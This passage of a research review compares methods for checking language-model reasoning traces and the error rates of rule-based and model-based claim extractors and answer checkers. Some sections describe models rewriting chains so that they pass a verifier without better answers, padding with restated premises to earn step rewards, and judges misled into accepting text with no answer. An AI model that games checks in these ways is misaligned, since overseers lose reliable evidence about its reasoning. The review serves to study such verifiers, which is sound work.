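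A printed SARA chain comes close to this. In one step, the model claims that a section of the tax code covers all agricultural labour. To support this claim, VeriCoT adds the "commonsense" premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The premise repeats the claim, so the solver's check adds no support for it.

Feng and colleagues' main safeguard is a language model that judges the premises. It compares premises from the source with the source text and assesses whether commonsense premises are acceptable in context. It rated 87 to 96 per cent of the source premises as well grounded, depending on the dataset, and accepted 83.9 per cent of the commonsense premises on SARA. The model can make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts.

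The translation can also lose part of a step. In a revised ProofWriter chain, the model concludes that the tiger visits the mouse because the mouse eats the tiger. The formulas for this step contain only the general rule and the statement "if the mouse eats the tiger, the tiger visits the mouse". They leave out the conclusion that the visit happens. The omission did no harm here because the conclusion was true, but the same formulas would pass in a puzzle where the mouse didn't eat the tiger.

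Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formulas follow from the premises, not that the original sentences or the premises are correct. They don't measure how often the translation is wrong.

### Rewriting a chain until it passes

Feng and colleagues also gave the model the verdicts on its failed chains and had it revise them. The figures below are for the version without the premise judge:

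| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass, before | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that pass, after | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| Right answers, before | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, after | 74.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

Many more chains passed, but the answers hardly improved. Some revisions may have corrected the reasoning without changing the answer, while others only made the chain easier to verify, as when the model deleted the caveat about jurisdiction in the tax example.

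A BioASQ example shows how a revision can hide a conflict. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are channels in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The original chain includes the claims that they pass only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and that they carry macromolecules, which are heavier. Z3 correctly finds a contradiction. In the revised chain, macromolecules pass through Cx43 channels, which are identified as connexin hemichannels. The 1,000-dalton limit remains, so the printed formulas imply that no macromolecules exist if any Cx43 channel exists. Z3 finds no contradiction because no formula asserts that a macromolecule exists.

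The verdicts also helped somewhat in training. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Claude's chains, chosen either at random or from those that passed. Training on passing chains gave an accuracy of 51.1 per cent on ProofWriter and 79.7 per cent on BioASQ, compared with 47.3 and 78.5 per cent for random chains. Further training to prefer passing chains over failing ones raised pass rates by about four points but barely changed accuracy.

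### VeryTrace: running the steps as a program

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a trace into something closer to a computer program. It keeps a state, which is a list of variables and their current values, and each step may change the state and make a claim. Ordinary code checks the parts it can run, and a language model audits the rest:

| Part of the trace | What the check tests | Checker |
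|---|---|---|
| References to premises | Each premise comes from the problem or an earlier step. | code |
| COMPUTE step | Running the expression gives the values in the trace. | code |
| Constraint written as an expression | It holds in every state, or in the final one. | code |
| Constraint in ordinary language | It holds in every state, or in the final one. | language model |
| ASSUME step | The assumption is consistent with the problem. | language model |
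| DEDUCE step | The claim follows from its premises by the rule it names. | language model |
| CONCLUDE step | The final answer follows from the earlier claims. | language model |

For example, suppose a robot starts at [3, 4], faces east and must never enter [5, 4]. A step that moves it forward becomes:

```
compute_expr: position = [position[0] + 1, position[1]]
updates:      position: [4, 4]
```

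The code runs the expression and gets [4, 4], so the step passes. It would reject an update to [4, 5]. If the robot moves forward again, the code gets [5, 4] and reports a broken constraint. So if the translation has recorded every move correctly, VeryTrace can check state-dependent claims, which the ETH Zurich pipeline skips.

However, code can't determine whether "forward" means adding one to the first coordinate. That interpretation is a DEDUCE step, which a language model judges. VeryTrace has no logic solver for deductions, although Zhong and colleagues hope to add one.

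The share of checks the code can handle depends on the subject. It handled 80.7 per cent of computation checks and 10.8 per cent of constraint checks on competition mathematics. On robot planning, it handled 62 to 71 per cent of computation checks and 36 to 43 per cent of constraint checks. On questions about family relationships, it handled only 2.8 per cent of computation checks and 0.8 per cent of constraint checks.

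### Keeping the trace out of the problem description

Zhong and colleagues translate in two stages. A language model first lists the facts, assumptions and constraints using only the problem, and a second call then translates the trace using that list. They withhold the trace from the first stage because the model might otherwise omit a rule that the trace breaks, which would make the trace appear valid.

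Combining the stages lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 90.0 to 86.7 per cent, a difference of one problem in 30. Success on small planning tasks fell from 94.7 to 88.4 per cent, while accuracy on the family questions rose slightly.

The published prompt for the second stage weakens the separation. It requires the translator to add any further assumptions in the trace to the problem description. The audit then tests each ASSUME step against that description, so a false assumption can be checked against a description that already includes it.

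Like SymStep, VeryTrace prescribes how the model writes its reasoning. Its mathematics prompt requires numbered steps, each with its premises, assumptions and changes to variables. An ordinary, rambling trace would probably be harder to translate into logic.

### What VeryTrace achieved

Zhong and colleagues tested their method on 30 problems from the AIME 2025 math competition; 300 planning tasks from LLM-BabyBench, in which a robot must reach a target in a grid world; and questions from CLUTRR about how characters in a story are related. When a trace failed, the model received a report of the errors and tried again, for up to five rounds. They compared their method with others, including Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft.

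| | AIME 2025 | LLM-BabyBench | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, unaided | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| with Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| with VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unaided | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36.7% |
| with VeryTrace | 26.7% | 36.3% | 61.7% |

The planning result is the most convincing. On AIME, Qwen solved only two more problems than it did unaided. On CLUTRR, where there was almost nothing for code to check, Chain-of-Verification did equally well. The paper reports a CLUTRR test of 1,048 questions, but all the scores in its main comparison are consistent with a test of 300.

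Llama's gains are harder to interpret because the Qwen model did all the translation and auditing. Llama therefore received feedback from a much stronger model, and that feedback could have helped even without the program.

To isolate the effect of the code, Zhong and colleagues replaced the code that checked computations and constraints with language-model audits. Qwen's accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent. Its success rate fell from 91 to 84 per cent on medium planning tasks and from 82 to 77 per cent on large ones, but rose from 98 to 99 per cent on small ones. The exact checks seem to help most when a plan is long and a model is more likely to lose track of the state.

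### How often VeryTrace's verdicts are wrong

Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier alone on school mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. It accepted 9.7 per cent of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4 per cent of the sound ones. These rates include both translation and auditing mistakes, so they don't measure translation errors alone.

For a more direct measure, a language model rated the faithfulness of translations from 1 to 10 in 400 runs on large planning tasks. The mean was 7.72 when the verifier reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it didn't. Under the scoring guide, 7 or 8 means "mostly faithful", with minor omissions, additions or rephrasings.

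Zhong and colleagues conclude that better translation goes with more reliable verification, but a difference of 0.17 is small when the scores in each group varied by 0.6 to 0.8. Either most wrong verdicts had a cause other than translation, or the rating didn't reflect the translation mistakes that caused them. A single wrong sign or missing constraint can reverse a verdict, even if the rest of the translation is perfect.

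### Checking while the model is still writing

An early mistake can affect every later step, so a check at the end may come too late. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model builds on it. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into logic, and Z3 tests whether its conclusion follows from its premises. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the premises come from the question or from acceptable common sense. If the combined score is too low, the model receives an explanation and tries again from that point.

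After two failed attempts, LogicTrack accepts the best-scoring version so that the model can continue, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed.

Across eight sets of questions, LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent. The share of questions with both a right answer and a fully verified chain rose more, from 21.5 to 46.6 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose only from 55.1 to 56.8 per cent, while the share with both rose from 9.2 to 32.8 per cent. This second measure favours LogicTrack because it relies on the same kind of check that LogicTrack uses to select steps, so a translation error that lets a bad step through during the search can also make the finished chain look better.

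### Why a valid step may be worthless

A step that restates a premise always passes an entailment test, because the premise can't be true while the step is false. The first step about Charlie passes this way, since it is identical to its premise. This does little harm when a checker is only used to find errors. But if developers reward a model for every valid step, it can earn the reward by repeating the clues.

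*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards only steps that are both valid and novel. Its training method, SPRING, has the model write a formula with each step, and Z3 checks the formula. A step is valid if it is consistent with the puzzle's general rules and clues and follows from them. It is novel if it is valid, does not follow from the general rules and the already accepted steps alone, and is not equivalent to a clue.

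In the earlier puzzle, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. The clues are that Bob has the fish and Alice does not have the dog.

| Step | Valid | Novel | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob has the fish. | yes | no | It repeats a clue. |
| 2. Nobody has two pets. | yes | no | It follows from the general rules. |
| 3. Alice has the cat. | yes | yes | It needs the clues. |
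| 4. Carol has the dog. | yes | no | It follows from steps 1 and 3 and the general rules. |

Step 4 is a real deduction and part of the solution, but it doesn't count as novel. It would if the trace had left out step 1, because the remaining steps would not rule out the fish for Carol. The definition therefore measures whether a step adds new information from the clues to the trace, not whether the inference is difficult.

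SPRING also rewards a correct final answer and penalises contradictions. With the full reward, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 73.7 per cent of the logic grid puzzles in ZebraLogic, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best version trained without rewards for its steps. Without the novelty reward, it solved 61.4 per cent, and its successful traces averaged 35 steps instead of 22. This suggests that the novelty reward discourages padding. However, Ali and colleagues didn't replace the novelty reward with one for validity, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model would repeat itself if every valid step earned a reward.

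SPRING still depends on translation because the model writes the formulas for the clues. Z3 checks that these formulas have exactly one solution, but mistranslated clues can also have a single solution. Ali and colleagues analyzed 184 ZebraLogic puzzles that the model got wrong and classified 84 as consistent with the solver. Some of these traces may have contained too few formal steps to expose the mistake. In others, the model may have mistranslated a clue and then reasoned correctly about the wrong puzzle.

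## Measured error rates of rule-based and language-model extraction

No published study seems to run patterns and a language model separately over the same reasoning traces and compare each list of extracted claims with one made by people. Berdoz and colleagues use both methods on the same Tents traces but don't report the error rate of either. Most of the available figures come from checking final answers, and the rest from court verdicts, hospital notes, tweets and chatbot answers. These figures apply to reasoning traces only by analogy.

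Checking final answers is only loosely analogous to extracting claims. An answer checker compares one short piece of text with a reference answer, while a claim extractor has to search pages of prose without knowing how many claims to expect. But rules can make some of the same mistakes in both tasks because they don't cover every way of expressing the same thing. They may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours", or miss a claim that is worded unusually.

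### Patterns that can't find the answer

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often fixed patterns failed to find the answer in a model's response to multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the patterns failed on 98.7 per cent of the responses from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and on none of those from Gemma-3 27B. For the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the failure rate was 5.2 per cent on ARC-Easy and 47.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder test.

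An extraction error rate measured on one model's writing may not hold for another's. When a grader finds no final answer in a response, the failure is easy to notice because every response should contain one. A missed claim in a reasoning trace can't be noticed this way because a trace has no fixed number of claims.

### Correct answers that rules reject

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to check short answers in subjects from physics to finance. They took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct and tested how often two other checkers agreed. The rule-based checker, built on the open-source library Math-Verify, accepted 22.2 per cent, and their trained model accepted 78.7 per cent. In one example, the rule-based checker rejected a student's answer of "4.9 N·m" because the reference answer was "4.9 J", although the two units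 are equivalent.

Every answer in this sample counts as correct, so the sample can only show how often a checker wrongly rejects an answer. A checker that approved everything would score 100 per cent. The comparison also favours the trained model, because Ma and colleagues trained it on Gemini's verdicts. Some of its agreement with Gemini may come from repeating Gemini's mistakes.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, gave the same trained model mathematics answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The model accepted 86 per cent of the correct ones, and about one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong.

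Rule-based checkers do much better on mathematics than on other subjects. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Two people judged 1,000 answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o. More than 99 per cent of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, and on average the checkers accepted 86 per cent of all correct answers. Math-Verify accepted only 47 per cent of the correct answers to questions from Ma and colleagues' collection, which covers many subjects. Ma and colleagues found a rate of 22.2 per cent with the same library, so the result evidently depends on which model wrote the answers and which model judged them.

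*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a widely used rule-based checker rejects correct answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the checker rejected about 226,000 of them for having the wrong content. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection as wrongful only if two language models both judged the answer correct. About 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5 per cent, were wrongful by this test. The paper's abstract describes the 38.5 per cent as a share of all responses, but 87,000 is less than 9 per cent of the more than one million responses.

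The count of wrongful rejections seems reliable. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the answers counted as wrongly rejected and found only one that was wrong. The count may be somewhat low, since they left out correct answers that only one of the two models recognised.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. The second was formatting, such as a missing space, and the third was notation, such as the interval (2, 5) in one and 2 < x < 5 in the other. A language model assigned these causes, so their exact order is less certain than the total.

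Better rules could prevent many of these rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. One study tested four configurations of popular mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of these answers. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. The result of comparing rules with a language model therefore depends partly on how much work went into the rules.

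### Wrong answers that models accept

Rule-based answer checkers seldom accept a wrong answer. Language models do so more often, according to most of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. They cite these figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| | Rule-based checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0% | 33.6% |

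If each checker received 1,000 answers, half of them correct, the rules would accept 448 of the 500 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The language model would accept 419 correct answers and 168 wrong ones, so 71 per cent of the answers it accepted would be correct.

Other models reject too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. Rules can also accept wrong answers if they test a substitute for the property that matters. For example, a test suite may pass a faulty program because no test covers the fault.

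Huang and colleagues also found that many language models can be misled into accepting text that contains no real answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were generally easier to mislead than models trained to give only a verdict. High accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent this, and one model became easier to mislead after training had made it more accurate. This would be a serious problem if developers used an extractor's output as a reward, because the model in training could learn to write text that the extractor misreads. It matters less if the extractor only describes finished traces.

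### Court verdicts

Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, compared patterns, a language model and a combination of the two for extracting the passage in Slovak criminal verdicts that describes what the offender did. The passage usually follows a set phrase such as "is found guilty that" and ends before the word for "thus". Courts often print the opening phrase with spaces between its letters, which makes it easy to recognise.

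Law students marked the correct passage in 400 verdicts. The simple patterns matched a few fixed phrases, while the advanced ones also allowed for irregular spacing and covered 40 opening expressions. The language model was Gemini Flash 2.0. In the combined method, the model read only the verdicts where the advanced patterns had no match.

| Method | Found a passage | Matched at least 95% of characters | Matched exactly |
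|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 40.5% | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| Advanced patterns | 97.0% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Language model | 98.8% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Patterns, then model | 99.5% | 92.0% | 11.5% |

At the 95 per cent threshold, the last three methods perform almost equally, with the combination beating the model alone by one verdict out of 400. But at exact match, the patterns and the combination do far worse than the model alone. The combination keeps whatever the patterns return, including their small errors.

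The model's output averaged 1,257 characters, so a passage of that length could differ by about 60 characters and still count as a match. Such errors do little harm to someone studying types of crime, but a single wrong character in a claim about a grid can change which cell the claim refers to.

Ordinary code probably accounts for part of the model's high exact score. When Bendová and colleagues compared 100 of the model's raw outputs with the verdicts, only 26 were exact copies, although another 71 were at least 95 per cent the same. Their program then found the corresponding passage in each verdict and replaced the model's version with it.

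They also tested the model on 200 difficult verdicts, including many in which the patterns had found nothing. Its success rate at the 95 per cent threshold fell from 91.8 to 84.0 per cent. These are the cases a fallback model receives, so its average accuracy on all documents overstates how well it will do as a fallback.

The difficult cases also show how the two methods can share a weakness. Bendová and colleagues had listed the patterns' typical opening and closing phrases in the model's prompt, which improved its results on ordinary verdicts. In nearly all the failures, the verdict used wording the prompt didn't cover, and the model reported, as instructed, that there was no such passage.

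### Hospital notes and tweets

Patterns performed much worse on hospital discharge summaries. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) compared several ways of finding acute kidney injury in 6,500 notes from an American hospital. The patterns flagged it in 3.5 per cent of the notes. A language model flagged it in 14.4 to 16.6 per cent, depending on the prompt, and the hospital's billing codes recorded it in 15.4 per cent.

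Murin describes the patterns as precise but limited in coverage. The limited coverage is plausible, because the patterns found less than a quarter of the cases if the billing codes are about right. But nobody had labelled the notes by hand, so the study can't establish any method's precision or recall. The billing codes are an imperfect standard too. The model never flagged the condition in 150 notes that had a code for it, and flagged it with all three prompts in 103 notes that didn't.

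Language models can also miss many claims when a text is loosely written. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) compared the claims that people and a language model found in a sample of tweets about an American election. The model's claims matched 190 of the 338 human ones, or 56 per cent, counting partial matches. In some of those partial matches, the model's claim was more general than the human one.

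The gap between patterns and models therefore seems to depend on how regular the text is. Slovak courts introduce the facts with a small set of phrases, so patterns can do nearly as well as a model once someone has collected those phrases. Doctors can describe a kidney injury by its name, an abbreviation or a laboratory value, and no short list of patterns covers them all. Regular text isn't enough, though, since the simple patterns missed more than half of the same verdicts.

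A puzzle trace probably falls between the two, since it mixes stock statements with looser wording. Patterns would probably catch a good share of the claims in some models' traces, but the share would vary by model, as the multiple-choice results suggest.

### How stable a language model's output is

Murin also tested how much the extracted information changed with the prompt and the model. He ran three prompts that asked for the same information on a small and a full-sized version of GPT-5.4. For the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories, changing the prompt on the full-sized model altered the result in about one note in eight, while changing the model altered it in almost half of the notes.

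Extraction patterns give the same output every time as long as the software doesn't change. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the answers tested. For repeatable results, researchers therefore have to record the exact version and settings of the rules as well as the model and prompt.

Murin's results also suggest that negative claims are particularly difficult to extract. For 17 other items, such as whether the patient had seen a palliative care team, the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". It was supposed to choose "no" only if the note explicitly ruled the item out. When two prompts gave different results, 68.6 per cent of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and 1.9 per cent between "yes" and "no".

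An extractor of Tents claims must likewise distinguish cells ruled out in the trace from cells never mentioned. If this is as hard for language models in puzzle traces as in hospital notes, extracted claims that a cell is empty need the most careful checking to confirm that they appear in the trace.

### How Claimify measures an extractor

Claimify is a language-model method for extracting factual claims from chatbot answers. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built it at Microsoft and proposed three measures of quality:

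- **Entailment:** if the source text is true, the extracted claim must be true.
- **Coverage:** the claims should include everything in the text that someone could verify and leave out what nobody could.
- **Decontextualization:** a reader should be able to understand and check each claim without the original text.

Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by dividing each sentence into small pieces of information. For example, the invented sentence "Happily, row 3 has two tents and column 2 has none" contains two verifiable pieces and one expression of feeling. An extractor that returns only the claim about row 3 has correctly recognised that the sentence contains a claim, but it covers only half of the verifiable content.

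In their test of decontextualization, a language model adds as much context as it can to an extracted claim, and a fact-checking system judges the claim with and without that context. If the verdicts differ, the extracted claim lacked context that mattered. In the earlier Tents example, "there is no tent at (1,3)" holds only under the assumption of a tent at (1,1), so an extractor that lost the assumption would fail this test.

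Claimify works through an answer one sentence at a time. It removes unverifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording and splits the result into separate claims. If it can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, including the clear parts. With GPT-4o, it dropped 3.2 per cent of sentences for this reason. This policy suits fact-checking, where a misread claim can lead to a false accusation. It is riskier for studying reasoning errors, because an ambiguous sentence may be where the reasoning went wrong.

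Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other language-model extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. In the table, precision is the share of covered information that was verifiable, and recall is the share of verifiable information that the claims covered. The last column gives the share of claims that passed the context test when the fact-checker used Google.

| Method | Claims | Entailed | Precision of coverage | Recall of coverage | Passed context test |
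|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 81.7% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 81.2% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify had the best balance of precision and recall. VeriScore's claims were slightly more precise but left out almost half of the verifiable information. DnD left out the least but had the highest share of claims that didn't follow from the text. Even good extractors missed about one piece of information in eight.

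The scores come from GPT-4o, with checks by Metropolitansky and Larson. They disagreed with its verdict on entailment for 5 of 80 claims, so the difference between 99.0 and 99.2 per cent is too small to be meaningful. The coverage scores exclude the 19 per cent of sentences for which GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed about whether there was anything to verify. Those sentences are probably the hardest, so including them might lower the scores.

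A text can also entail a claim without stating it. An extractor could add the implied consequences that the ETH Zurich prompt forbids and still score perfectly, so Claimify's 99 per cent isn't an estimate of how often a language model adds claims that a trace doesn't make.

### Three ways to combine patterns and a model

An extraction pipeline can combine patterns with a language model in several ways. It can use the model only where the patterns fail, as Bendová and colleagues did. It can have the model complete a draft list made by the patterns. It can also run both separately, merge their lists and screen the result. The ETH Zurich pipeline uses drafting, merging and screening together.

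| | Model only where patterns fail | Pattern draft completed by a model | Separate lists, merged and screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed claims | Further claims in any sentence where a pattern has matched | Claims that neither the patterns nor the model found | Fewest before screening, which may delete some |
| Invented claims | Few, because the model reads only part of the trace | Any that the model adds | Most before screening, which may leave some |
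| Cost | Lowest | The model reads the whole trace once | The model reads the whole trace, then checks the list |
| Repeatability | Highest | Varies with the model | Varies at both extraction and screening |

These entries are inferred mainly from how the methods work, because no study has compared all three on the same traces. The fallback method has the best figures. On mathematics answers, Huang and colleagues found that adding a language model raised recall by about three percentage points over rules alone and kept precision above 98 per cent. The combination also had higher recall than some small models alone, because those models sometimes reasoned their way to rejecting a straightforward correct answer.

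A fallback is harder to apply to a trace, because the program has to detect when the patterns have failed. It could send the model every sentence in which no pattern matched. In the invented excerpt used earlier to illustrate the ETH Zurich pipeline, the patterns found six of ten claims and matched nothing in two of the eight sentences. Sending the model those two sentences, with enough surrounding text to understand them, would add two more claims and raise recall to 80 per cent. The fallback would still miss the claim "so none are left to place there", because a pattern had already matched the column total in the same sentence.

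Completing a draft avoids this problem, since the model reads everything. A program could also lock the claims that the patterns found, so that the model could add claims but not change the locked ones. That would make part of the list repeatable but also preserve any mistakes from the patterns, such as the slightly misplaced passages in the Slovak verdicts.

The quality of a merged list depends on how well its claims are screened. A screening model receives a candidate claim and decides whether to accept it, much as an answer checker does with an answer. If a merged list had 100 real claims and 12 invented ones, and the screening model erred at the rates in the MATH-500 comparison, about 84 real claims and 4 invented ones would remain. Precision would rise from 89 to 95 per cent, but about 16 real claims would be lost. The actual error rates for screening may be quite different.

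A simple program could do some of the screening with very little computation. The extractor would have to quote the exact words each claim is based on, and the program would reject any claim whose quotation doesn't appear in the trace. Bendová and colleagues similarly match each output to the source. The program couldn't detect when the extractor misreads a genuine quotation, so a person or a model would still have to judge whether the quoted words support the claim.

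The best choice depends on which error does more harm. For someone looking for the first false claim in a trace, missing it is the worse error, so they would do better to use separate lists and light screening, then read the doubtful claims by hand. For comparing thousands of traces from one model, a fallback takes less compute and is more repeatable. However, its omissions would distort a comparison between models if the patterns suit one model's wording better than another's.
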